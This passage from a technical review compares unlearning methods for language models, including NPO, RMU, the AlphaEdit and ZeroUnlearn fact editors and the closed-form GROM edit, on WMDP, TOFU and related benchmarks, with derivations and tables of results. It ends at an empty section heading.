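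The same loss on the same model has thus left biology almost untouched in one study and destroyed the model in another. No single row represents "NPO on WMDP", and a new method that beats one of these rows may do so only because of the settings used for that row. Scores are also easier to compare within a study than across studies, since the unmodified Zephyr's MMLU score differs by three points between the two halves of the table. All three comparisons measure side effects with MMLU alone. Ataee and Triantafillou have measured NPO's damage to adjacent knowledge, and Batorski and colleagues have scored NPO against a closed-form edit.

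### Particular texts and a whole field

The results may be weak because these losses suit a different task. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. This goal fits TOFU, because the forget set contains exactly the facts to remove, and researchers can train a model without it for comparison. The WMDP forget sets contain only a sample of the knowledge in a field, and to build a comparison model, researchers would have to repeat the original training on web text with the whole field left out.

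The loss measures only the likelihood of the exact wording of those papers. Most of that wording is ordinary scientific English, and every token counts equally. Training can therefore make a virology paper less likely by making the model worse at English in general, which would lower its MMLU score. The model can also assign slightly lower probability to every token, which is enough to shrink NPO's weight but leaves the facts in place. RMU changes internal features shared by many texts in the field, so its effect should carry over more easily to questions worded differently.

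Yang and colleagues give an example from another task, training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. NPO cut the probability of the main fragment of "Voldemort" to almost zero, but cut that of "Snape" by only 0.6%. It also cut the probability of "a" by 53% and "the" by 38%. Because they picked these tokens by hand, the figures show that NPO can miss its target in this way but don't measure how often it does.

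The same task also complicates the explanation, because the Harry Potter books are particular texts, yet the results resemble those on WMDP. NPO lowered the model's score on questions about the books from 40.0 to only 25.2, and MMLU fell from 60.5% to 54.8%. Gradient ascent lowered the score to zero and MMLU to 24.9%. The breadth of the target may therefore matter less than how the model acquired the knowledge. A model learns about TOFU's invented authors in a few passes over one small dataset, but its training data includes many documents about Harry Potter and virology that aren't in the forget set.

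Better tuning and retain data might close much of the gap for output-based losses, and there is some evidence for this. Li and colleagues tuned RMU for this benchmark and model, whereas NPO's designers did not tune NPO for them. Tang and Khanna added a term that pushes the activations of forget texts away from those of retain texts. With it, gradient difference kept MMLU at 53.0% instead of 48.6%, while cybersecurity accuracy hardly changed, at 26.8%. *CALIBURN* introduces a method that sets each token's weight from the model's current confidence in it, so that it pushes hard only on tokens the model still expects. Without retain data, the method reached 28.7% on cybersecurity with MMLU at 53.0%, and 28.4% on biology with MMLU at 51.4%.

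But in these three studies, every output-based method that brought Zephyr's cybersecurity accuracy below 30% left MMLU at about 53% or lower. RMU with retain data kept MMLU at 57% or more in the two studies where it started at 58.1%. This gap of about four points is well outside the noise on a test as large as MMLU.

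## AlphaEdit and ZeroUnlearn: fact editors used to delete knowledge

Researchers designed the best-known weight editors, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to correct individual facts, such as the name of a country's capital. Others have since used them to delete facts, and ZeroUnlearn adapts the same methods to do so. In tests on short facts, these editors have sometimes left the model's general ability almost intact, but often when they removed little of the target knowledge. They can also damage other facts about the same subject.

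### From a fact to a weight change

These editors treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) explain the procedure with the false fact that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore. The editor takes the input vector, called the key, that a chosen down-projection matrix receives at the last token of "Malaysia". Without changing any weights, it uses gradient descent to search for an output vector, called the value, that would make the model continue "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". It then uses a least-squares formula to change the matrix so that the key produces the new value.

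Researchers often use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They corrupt the model's representation of the subject until it no longer gives the right answer, restore one layer's original activations, and measure how far the probability of the answer recovers. The layer that produces the largest recovery isn't always the safest to edit. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that recovery at the subject's last token often peaked in the early layers, but editing those layers badly damaged general ability. On two Llama models, they edited the middle layers instead.

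ROME changes one fact at a time and forces the key to produce exactly the new value. MEMIT changes many facts together, spreads the change over several layers and minimises

L = λ Σ ‖*Ŵk*₀ − *Wk*₀‖² + Σ ‖*Ŵk*₁ − *v*₁‖²

where *Ŵ* is the edited matrix, *k*₀ runs over a sample of retained keys, and *k*₁ and *v*₁ run over the keys and new values of the edited facts. If the matrices *K*₀, *K*₁ and *V*₁ hold these vectors as columns, the best change is

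Δ = (*V*₁ − *WK*₁) *K*₁ᵀ (λ*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT's protection of the retained keys is therefore soft.

AlphaEdit uses a null-space constraint instead. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, set out the steps. AlphaEdit first computes the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, the covariance of the retained keys (without subtracting their mean). Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue is the total squared length of the retained keys along that direction. AlphaEdit collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix *U*₀ and forms the projector

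*P* = *U*₀*U*₀ᵀ

Multiplying a key by *P* keeps only the part that lies in directions the retained keys hardly use. If those eigenvalues are exactly zero, *PK*₀ = 0, so a change of the form Δ*P* has no effect on the outputs for retained keys, however large Δ is. The best change of this form is again a single formula:

Δ*P* = (*V*₁ − *WK*₁) *K*₁ᵀ*P* (*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + λ*I*)⁻¹

Here *K*ₚ holds the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds, and λ now limits the size of the change.

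### What the projector protects

A small example shows what this guarantee covers. Suppose the retained key is (1, 0, 0), the forget key is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the edit should change the output for the forget key by a vector *d*. The covariance has eigenvalue 1 along the first axis and 0 along the other two, so *P* sets the first entry of a key to zero and keeps the rest. The projected forget key is (0, 0.8, 0). The smallest suitable weight change is *d* times the row (0, 1.25, 0), because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Without the projector, it would be *d* times (0.6, 0.8, 0).

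| Key | Output change without the projector | Output change with the projector |
|---|---|---|
| Retained, (1, 0, 0) | 0.6*d* | 0 |
| Forget, (0.6, 0.8, 0) | *d* | *d* |
| Benign but not listed, (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48*d* | 0.75*d* |

The projector fully protects the retained key, but the unlisted benign key moves by 0.75*d*, which is further than it would move without the projector. Because the edit can't use the first axis, it has to make a larger change along the second to reach the same *d*, and the benign key shares that second axis. The guarantee therefore covers only combinations of the retained keys.

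The protection of retained outputs also becomes approximate when eigenvalues are small but not zero. Replace the retained key with two others, (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −0.1, 0). The eigenvalues are now 2, 0.02 and 0. If the editor treats 0.02 as zero, it computes the same edit as before, and the retained outputs move by 0.125*d* in opposite directions. If it treats 0.02 as nonzero, *P* keeps only the third entry of each key. The forget key's third entry is zero, so no edit is possible.

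This choice also arises with real editors. Lin and colleagues sampled 100,000 encyclopedia entries to represent general knowledge. That many keys in a space of several thousand dimensions will usually have some component in every direction, so the result depends on the cutoff below which an eigenvalue counts as zero.

### ZeroUnlearn's neutral target

To delete a fact, an editor needs a value that stands for "no answer". *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used refusals such as "I don't know". ZeroUnlearn uses a neutral target, such as the internal representation of the end-of-text marker, so that the model stops instead of answering.

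ZeroUnlearn also differs from AlphaEdit in restricting the outputs that the edited matrix can produce, rather than the inputs that the change can affect. It multiplies the matrix from the left, so that *Ŵ* = *DW*, and requires every output of *Ŵ* to be orthogonal to the old outputs for the forgotten facts. If the columns of *V* are an orthonormal basis for the span of those old outputs, the projector onto the allowed outputs is *I* − *VV*ᵀ. Under this constraint, a least-squares formula moves the outputs for the forget keys toward the neutral target and keeps the retained outputs close to their old values.

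The hard constraint guarantees removal of the old output directions, but retained knowledge has only soft protection. For example, if a forgotten fact produced the output (1, 0) before the edit and a retained text produced (0.6, 0.8), the edited matrix can't produce output along the first axis for any input, so the closest it can come to the retained output is (0, 0.8).

This loss is small for a few facts, but each additional fact can remove another dimension. In Llama-3.2-3B, the matrix has about 3,000 output dimensions, so 1,000 facts could take up a third of them. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend the method for small numbers of facts and offer a variant, ZeroUnlearn-GD, for larger numbers. The variant adds a change to the matrix, protects the retained keys with a projector like AlphaEdit's, and only penalises similarity to the old outputs. Its exact solution would require inverting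 a matrix with *d*² rows, where *d* is the model's width, so the variant uses gradient descent, as fine-tuning does.

The formula is also only one part of the method. Finding the keys and values took most of the time in Lin and colleagues' tests, where the full ZeroUnlearn procedure took about 0.04 hours for 10 facts and more than three hours for 1,000.

### Editors on TOFU and ZsRE

Batorski and colleagues used TOFU's questions about invented authors to compare the four editors with fine-tuning. They gave every editor the same method for finding values and the same retained covariance, so the editors differed only in how they computed the weight change. Forgetting scores run from 0 to 1. The wording score is 1 minus the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answer and the true one.

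The extraction score is 1 minus extraction strength. To measure extraction strength, the model predicts each token of the answer given the true tokens before it. Extraction strength is the share of the answer covered by the unbroken run of correct predictions at its end. If the model predicts only the last 5 tokens of a 20-token answer correctly, extraction strength is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. Utility combines nine scores on retained invented authors, real authors and world facts.

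| Method | Wording, 5% | Extraction, 5% | Utility, 5% | Wording, 10% | Extraction, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Trained without the forget set | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| ROME | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MEMIT | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
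| AlphaEdit | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| GROM | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

On TOFU-5%, AlphaEdit kept utility at 0.61, compared with 0.62 for the original model, but its extraction score, where higher means more forgetting, was only 0.08. The model no longer gave the old answers unprompted, but it could still complete them almost as well as before when given the true words. AlphaEdit avoided side effects on this test largely because it left most of the knowledge in place. On TOFU-10%, its extraction score rose from 0.29 to 0.81, and utility fell from 0.60 to 0.50. The 10% test requires twice as many deletions but also uses a much smaller model, so the number of deletions may not explain the whole difference.

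On TOFU-10%, NPO scored higher than all four fact editors on both extraction and utility. The editors scored higher than NPO on wording, but their scores were also far above the 0.62 of a model that had never seen the forget set. A high wording score can simply mean that the model refuses or writes something unrelated.

Methods with equal utility scores can also do different kinds of damage. On TOFU-5%, ROME and NPO both scored 0.57, but NPO did more harm close to the target and ROME did more far from it. NPO lowered ROUGE-L from 0.98 to 0.47 on the retained invented authors, but only from 0.93 to 0.91 on real authors. ROME lowered the same scores to 0.67 and 0.62. This contrast did not recur on TOFU-10%, where ROME scored below NPO in all three areas.

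ZsRE is a question-answering set commonly used to test fact editors. Batorski and colleagues used Lin and colleagues' released code to delete 50 ZsRE facts at a time, with 1,000 others as the retain set. Before editing, Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer targeted for deletion on 40.4% of the prompts. After editing, it still did so on 40.5% with ROME, 35.2% with MEMIT, 34.1% with AlphaEdit and 32.7% with ZeroUnlearn. Accuracy on neighbouring questions stayed within one percentage point of the original 29.9%, but this is weak evidence that the edits were precise, because they removed so little.

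GROM lowered the figure to 4.1% with no loss on the neighbouring questions. But in this test it edited only the model's final matrix, which turns internal activations into scores for the next token. It may therefore have made the answer words less likely without changing the layers thought to store the facts.

### A thousand deletions

Lin and colleagues deleted 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows their results on MCF, a set of factual statements for testing edits. The middle columns give the old answer's score on the original prompt and on reworded versions of it, and the accuracy on neighbouring facts.

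| Method | Old answer (%) | Old answer, reworded (%) | Neighbours (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 12.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | above 1,000 |
| ROME | 21.9 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 13.1 |

The more an editor removed, the more it damaged neighbouring facts. ZeroUnlearn-GD deleted every old answer on the original prompts but lost 40% of the accuracy on neighbours, compared with 24% for AlphaEdit. Perplexity barely changed, so someone who measured only fluency would have missed the damage. AlphaEdit's deletion also depended heavily on wording, with about half of the original score remaining when the prompts were reworded.

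On ZsRE, the same editors again removed less. ZeroUnlearn-GD lowered the old-answer score from 33.8% to 25.3% and neighbour accuracy from 29.6% to 25.3%.

All the editors did far less damage than gradient ascent, but the comparison is uneven because the editors could use general text to protect other knowledge, while gradient ascent had only the forget set. The results show only that editing is safer than the crudest form of fine-tuning.

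### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

*Editing as Unlearning* includes stronger baselines. Li, Wang and colleagues deleted 40 real-world facts that the models had learned in pretraining. They also fine-tuned the models on invented sales and employment contracts from the PISTOL dataset, then deleted 20 of those facts. Each cell below gives the ROUGE score on the forget set, then on the retain set. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.82 and Mistral-7B scored 0.86 on the real-world facts, and both scored 1.0 on the contracts.

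| Method | Llama-2, real facts | Mistral, real facts | Llama-2, contracts | Mistral, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| Preference training on refusals | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

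AlphaEdit did well on real-world facts. On Llama-2, it removed more of the targeted knowledge than gradient difference did and kept more of the rest. On the contracts, it removed nearly all the targeted knowledge but also destroyed most of what it should have kept, while gradient difference kept at least three-quarters.

Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that models may store knowledge from pretraining and fine-tuning differently. Another possible cause, based on the worked example, is that the projector gave the other contracts little protection, because a general sample of retained keys is unlikely to represent invented contracts. Models learn hazardous knowledge in pretraining, as they do the real-world facts, but this knowledge, like the contracts, has many close neighbours that a general sample may miss.

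ROME made the models useless in all four tests, mainly because it made too many separate edits. To reduce the number of edits, Li, Wang and colleagues joined several questions into one and edited them together, which works only for deletion because many questions can then share the same refusal. They scored each method by adding the retain score to 1 minus the forget score, so 2 is perfect and a broken model gets about 1. When they deleted 80 facts from Llama-2 in groups of five, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64 and slightly above gradient difference at 1.60.

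The edited models did not always refuse sensibly. In one example, AlphaEdit removed the answer, but the model then produced odd tokens, such as times of day. Twenty human raters judged the answers better when the model had written a refusal tailored to each question before the edit.

### Other facts about the same subject

The result of a neighbour test depends on which facts count as neighbours. In CounterFact, the dataset behind MCF, they are facts about a different subject with the same relation, such as the capital of another country. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, test other facts about the same subject. For instance, a model made to unlearn which prize Einstein won should still answer correctly when asked where he was born. They excluded retained facts from which the forgotten one could be reached within three steps in a knowledge graph.

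The table gives their results for question-and-answer prompts. Forgetting is 1 minus the ROUGE-L overlap with the forgotten answer, and the neighbour score is the overlap on retained facts.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, forgetting | Llama-3-8B, neighbours | Mistral-7B, forgetting | Mistral-7B, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
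| NPO | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

NPO removed more of the target knowledge than AlphaEdit and preserved more of the other knowledge on both models. The same was true with fill-in-the-blank prompts. NPO's neighbour scores are higher than the original models', probably because fine-tuning brought the wording of the answers closer to the reference, so they don't show that the models' knowledge improved. But AlphaEdit's drop of 22 to 28 points on the neighbour questions is hard to explain by wording alone.

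A likely explanation is that editors take the key from the last token of the subject's name and average it over random prefixes so that the edit works in many contexts. The averaged key mostly represents Einstein, not the prize. Questions about his birthplace produce a similar key at that token, and a projector can't separate two facts whose keys are nearly the same, so an edit to the prize fact is likely to affect answers about his birthplace too.

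In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern with whole networks of facts. They built knowledge graphs in biology, physics, history and economics, each running from broad concepts down to specific facts, such as the year scientists discovered the DNA double helix. They then applied AlphaEdit and a fine-tuning method called ReLearn to 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters.

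AlphaEdit could spread its changes to related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the target was a broad concept. ReLearn mostly had the opposite problem and failed to carry the change beyond the target. The experiment replaced facts with new ones instead of deleting them, so it is only indirect evidence about unlearning. But hazardous knowledge is also a broad target, the kind for which AlphaEdit spread its changes most.

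### Damage from thousands of edits

Deleting a whole field would take many more edits than these tests used. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices grew with every batch, reaching about twice their original values under AlphaEdit and more than ten times under MEMIT. Layer 8's share of the total length of the vectors that the blocks add to the residual stream rose from about 1% before editing to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT.

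A few very long vectors then dominate the residual stream, an effect that RMU produces deliberately on hazardous text. Gupta and colleagues measured it on ordinary Wikipedia passages, the kind of text from which editors commonly sample the keys they preserve. An exact null-space constraint would have kept the outputs for those keys fixed, so the growth under AlphaEdit suggests that small violations add up over thousands of edits.

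Gupta and colleagues reduced the damage by modifying MEMIT in two ways. They stopped the search for each value as soon as the new answer became the most likely one, and they added a penalty on the size of the weight change. With both changes, the model's average score on six general tasks held up through all 10,000 edits. Some of the damage therefore comes from edits that are stronger than necessary. However, these edits inserted new facts, and it's unclear whether deletions would still work under the same limits.

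Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit with its released code and confirmed its main results. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, 99% had succeeded. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, close to the published 67.9%. AlphaEdit's guarantee held up better on ZsRE, where the neighbour score did not fall.

The same model's general ability declined sharply beyond 5,000 edits. Its F1 score on MMLU dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. It also became worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

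The results on the edited facts were more erratic. On an older model, GPT-J, the success rate was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000. If damage simply accumulated with more edits, the success rate should not have recovered, and Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out an error in the evaluation.

They also measured a fluency score of 569 for the edited Llama-3-8B, while the original AlphaEdit paper reports 622. The gap is unexplained, but it does not show that editing reduced fluency, because the unedited model also scored 569 in their tests. The score measures the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences, so it detects repetition but can be high for varied nonsense.

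A fault in the text-generation code explains part of the problem. When Suresh and Hariharan replaced that code, the unedited model's consistency score, which compares its writing with reference texts, moved closer to the published value. The edited models still wrote incoherently, and it is unclear whether the edits or another fault in the code caused this.

AlphaEdit also failed on some newer model designs. In Gemma-2, a normalisation step rescales the output of the MLP block before the model adds it to the residual stream, so the edit does not have the effect it was calculated to have. After 2,000 edits on ZsRE, Gemma-2 gave the new answer only 0.4% of the time, and its accuracy on neighbouring questions fell from 12.4% to 0.5%.

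### Why WMDP does not suit these editors

Batorski and colleagues left all four fact editors out of their WMDP comparison because the editors need a list of triples. For each fact, an editor needs the position of the subject's last token and the object to replace. WMDP's forget sets are research papers and passages of code, with no subjects or objects marked.

A developer could have a language model extract triples from the papers, but much of the hazardous material would be hard to express that way. Although the name of a virus's receptor fits into a triple, a laboratory procedure or the ability to find a flaw in assembly code doesn't fit easily. A list long enough to cover a field could also run to thousands of facts, the range in which AlphaEdit damaged Llama-3-8B.

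Even with a good list of triples, the choice of key would probably cause problems. The subject of a dangerous fact is often something harmless to discuss, such as a common virus, and an edit at the virus's name could also affect the introductory facts that a biology student needs. GROM doesn't need triples because it collects keys at every token of the forget papers.

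## GROM: a closed-form edit against fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio

In August 2026, Batorski and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a closed-form edit with fine-tuning on hazardous knowledge. They applied the edit, GROM (Gradient-free Rapid One-shot Machine-unlearning), and six fine-tuning methods to the same model with the same biology target. GROM preserved more general knowledge than the other six methods, but the edited model still lost ten points on MMLU, and GROM scored only slightly better than NPO overall.

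### The objective and its solution

GROM adds a change *P* to a down-projection matrix *W*. (In AlphaEdit, *P* stood for the projector. Here it is the weight change itself.) One forward pass over the forget texts and one over the retain texts supply the keys, taken at every token. The *s* forget keys form the columns of a matrix *X*_f, and the *r* retain keys form the columns of *X*_r. A third matrix, *D*, has one column per forget key, which holds the desired change in the output for that key. GROM minimises

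L(*P*) = (*w*_r/*r*) ‖*PX*_r‖² + (*w*_f/*s*) ‖*PX*_f − *D*‖² + μ‖*P*‖²

The first term penalises any change in the retained outputs, and the second penalises the gap between the actual and desired changes on forget keys. The third, a ridge penalty, keeps the edit small. The positive constants *w*_r, *w*_f and μ weight the three terms. Dividing by *r* and *s* turns the sums into averages, so a set's weight doesn't depend on how many tokens it has.

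To solve this, collect everything that multiplies *P* twice into one matrix, where *I* is the identity:

*A* = (*w*_r/*r*) *X*_r*X*_rᵀ + (*w*_f/*s*) *X*_f*X*_fᵀ + μ*I*

The gradient of the loss is then 2*PA* − 2(*w*_f/*s*) *DX*_fᵀ. Setting it to zero and multiplying by the inverse of *A* gives

*P*\* = (*w*_f/*s*) *DX*_fᵀ*A*⁻¹

The ridge penalty guarantees that the inverse exists, because it adds μ to every eigenvalue of a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. It also makes the loss strictly convex, so *P*\* is the only minimum.

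Scaling all three weights by the same factor leaves *P*\* unchanged. Batorski and colleagues therefore fix *w*_f at 1 and set μ to ρ times the average diagonal entry of *A*. A user still has to choose the retain weight *w*_r, the ridge scale ρ, the strength of the target in *D* and the layer to edit.

### Soft penalties and hard constraints

GROM's protection of retained text is soft, like MEMIT's. A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from a null-space constraint. Suppose the matrix has one row, the retained keys are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the forget key is (0.6, 0.8), and the edit should raise the forget output by 1. With *w*_r = 10, *w*_f = 1 and μ = 0.01, the matrix *A* has rows (10.37, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.75). The formula then gives *P*\* = (0.009, 1.061), which raises the forget output by 0.85.

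The table repeats the calculation with larger retain weights and with a hard constraint, which has no ridge penalty here. As with AlphaEdit, the hard constraint depends on whether the editor treats the smaller eigenvalue, 0.02, as zero. The last column shows a harmless text that is not in the retain set and has the key (0.8, 0.6).

| Protection | Forget text | Retained text 1 | Retained text 2 | Unlisted harmless text |
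|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, *w*_r = 10 | 0.85 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.64 |
| Soft, *w*_r = 100 | 0.39 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| Soft, *w*_r = 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hard, 0.02 treated as zero | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.75 |
| Hard, 0.02 treated as nonzero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard constraint allows either the full edit or none, while the soft penalty also allows partial edits. But whenever there is an edit, the harmless text moves about three-quarters as far as the forget text, so raising the retain weight protects the harmless text only by weakening the whole edit. If the user then asks for a larger change to compensate, the damage returns. A high retain weight therefore does not prove strong protection unless the strength of the target is also known.

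The retain weight matters in real models as well. On TOFU-10%, with the strength held fixed, a retain weight of zero reduced the model's utility to zero. At a weight of 1,600, the model kept its utility but forgot little, with a forgetting score of 0.37 compared with 0.91 at the chosen weight of 100. The ridge scale mattered much less. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 changed the combined score by only 0.005.

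*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents UUE, a newer method that uses the hard version on WMDP. UUE inserts an extra matrix after the MLP block instead of changing the down-projection. The matrix starts as the identity, and removing it restores the original model. The closed-form solution pushes the block's outputs on forget texts toward the opposite of vectors that would make the model more confident in those texts.

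UUE allows changes only along directions in which the retained outputs have an eigenvalue below a threshold γ. If *E* is the change and *H*_R holds the retained outputs as columns, then

‖*EH*_R‖ ≤ √γ ‖*E*‖

With a threshold of γ = 0.01, the total change in the retained outputs is at most a tenth of the size of the edit. A lower threshold reduces this limit but leaves fewer directions available for the edit.

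In Wang and colleagues' tests on TOFU, changing the threshold had a fairly small effect. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 caused almost no extra forgetting and lowered the overlap with the correct answers on retained questions from 0.923 to 0.908. Removing the projection did much more damage.

### A target close to RMU's

On most benchmarks, GROM's target pushes the output away from the next word of the forget text. This would do little on WMDP, where the model only has to pick an answer letter. For WMDP, Batorski and colleagues instead draw one random unit vector *u* and set the target change at every forget token to *cu*, where the constant *c* is the edit strength.

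Like GROM, RMU steers activations on hazardous text in a fixed random direction and uses Wikitext to keep other activations close to their original values. The two also use similar layers, layer 7 of Zephyr for RMU and layer 8 of Llama-3 for GROM. They differ mainly in how they find the weight change. RMU takes many gradient steps on the MLP blocks of three layers, while GROM solves one equation for one matrix.

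The two methods have slightly different targets, however. As Li and colleagues define it, RMU's loss pulls the whole activation to the point *cu*, whatever it was before, while GROM adds *cu* to the existing output. If two hazardous texts received exactly the same shift from GROM, their activations would differ as much after the edit as before, whereas RMU would remove that difference if training fully succeeded. GROM therefore leaves the information in the activation and relies on the added vector being long enough to make that information relatively small when the next block rescales its input.

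Because every column of *D* is the same, the solution also becomes simpler than the general formula suggests. Let *m* be the average forget key. Then *DX*_fᵀ = *cs* *um*ᵀ, and the edit is

*P*\* = *cw*_f *um*ᵀ*A*⁻¹

For any key *x*, the output therefore moves along *u* by *c* × *g*(*x*), where *g*(*x*) = *w*_f *m*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x* is a scalar score. In effect, GROM fits a linear regression with a target score of 1 for every forget key and 0 for every retain key, then shifts each token's output in proportion to its score.

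A harmless virology lecture probably has keys much closer to those of the forget papers than to those of Wikipedia articles about sport or history, so it would get a fairly high score. A linear score also can't pick out a combination of features, such as "influenza" together with "enhancement", unless the model already represents that combination in the key. RMU changes earlier layers too, so it could in principle learn to separate such cases. Batorski and colleagues report no scores by subject, although calculating them would take little compute.

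The formula also lets a developer calculate exactly how the edit would change if one text were left out of the forget set, without solving the whole problem again. In a test with 400 TOFU examples and the random-direction target, leaving out the most influential example changed the edit by 3.9% of its size. A developer could use the same calculation to find papers that contribute heavily to an edit and check whether they belong in the forget set.

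### The WMDP-Bio results

Batorski and colleagues edited the down-projection in layer 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a strength of 45, a retain weight of 1,000 and a ridge scale of 0.03. The forget keys came from the WMDP biology papers and the retain keys from WikiText, which they found essential for preserving MMLU performance. They chose layer 8 based on earlier work on WMDP and compared different layers only on the other benchmarks.

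The fine-tuning baselines included NPO, SimNPO, gradient difference and UnDIAL, which trains the model to imitate its own earlier predictions but with lower scores for the words to forget. The other two baselines train the model to answer "I don't know", one with the ordinary training loss and the other with direct preference optimization. The forgetting score is 1 minus accuracy on the biology questions, so a model that guesses at random scores about 0.75. The combined score is the average of the forgetting score and the MMLU score.

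| Method | Minutes | Forgetting | MMLU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| GROM | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 21.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know", ordinary loss | 20.2 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| "I don't know", preference loss | 23.9 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| UnDIAL | 20.9 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Gradient difference | 20.2 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

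GROM's removal strength was 92%, and it lowered MMLU by ten points, a quarter of the model's margin over chance. This is the smallest loss in the table, but it is still large. NPO had a slightly higher removal strength, 96%, but lowered MMLU by 14 points. Gradient difference matched NPO's removal strength but reduced MMLU to chance.

The combined score makes the ranking look more definite than it is. A model that guessed every answer would score 0.50, which is better than the original model's 0.46. GROM leads NPO by 0.01 when forgetting and MMLU have equal weight, but NPO would come first if forgetting counted more than twice as much as MMLU. The two-point difference in forgetting is within the sampling error of a test with 1,273 questions, but the four-point difference on MMLU is too large to be sampling error alone.

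The difference in speed is much clearer. GROM takes 0.2 minutes to collect the keys, compute the solution and write the new weights, and the baselines ran on the same type of processor. GROM also uses a fixed number of keys, so a larger forget set doesn't make it slower. In the time one baseline takes to train, a developer could compute about a hundred edits with different settings, though testing each of them would take longer.

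### Which matrix to edit

Batorski and colleagues repeated the experiment with other matrices, using the same target for each. Editing the attention block's output matrix gave a combined score of 0.62 on WMDP, nearly the same as the 0.63 for the down-projection, which also writes directly into the residual stream.

The other three matrices gave much lower scores. Editing the matrix that produces the content passed between tokens gave 0.48. Editing the matrix that widens the vector in the MLP block gave 0.46, as did editing the one that produces attention queries, the vectors used to select which other tokens each token reads from. The unmodified model also scores 0.46, so these two edits may have done almost nothing, or they may have removed some knowledge and lowered MMLU by an equal amount. Only the combined scores are available, so either is possible.

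These results support the usual choice of a matrix that writes directly to the residual stream. They give less support for choosing the MLP block over the attention block, at least for WMDP.

### Seeds and baseline tuning

The WMDP results come from a single random direction, drawn with seed 0, and Batorski and colleagues report no repeated runs. On TOFU-10%, GROM's combined score varied by up to 0.006 across seeds, which is more than half its lead over NPO on WMDP. Those runs used the next-word target, which has no random direction, so the variation on WMDP could be larger. Testing several directions would be worthwhile because one choice of direction halved the MMLU score in Chen and colleagues' experiments with RMU variants.

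The baselines might also have done better with other settings. Each ran for 500 steps with four texts per step. For NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference, Batorski and colleagues followed published recipes from work on Zephyr-7B, and they describe no search for better learning rates or retain weights on Llama-3. NPO's results on Zephyr ranged from almost no removal to complete collapse depending on the settings, so a four-point gap on MMLU could well disappear with tuning.

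The two "I don't know" methods are also probably unsuited to this task, because they need questions that the model can learn to reply to, and the WMDP forget set consists of papers. Wang and colleagues left such methods out of their own WMDP tests for this reason.

### The missing RMU result

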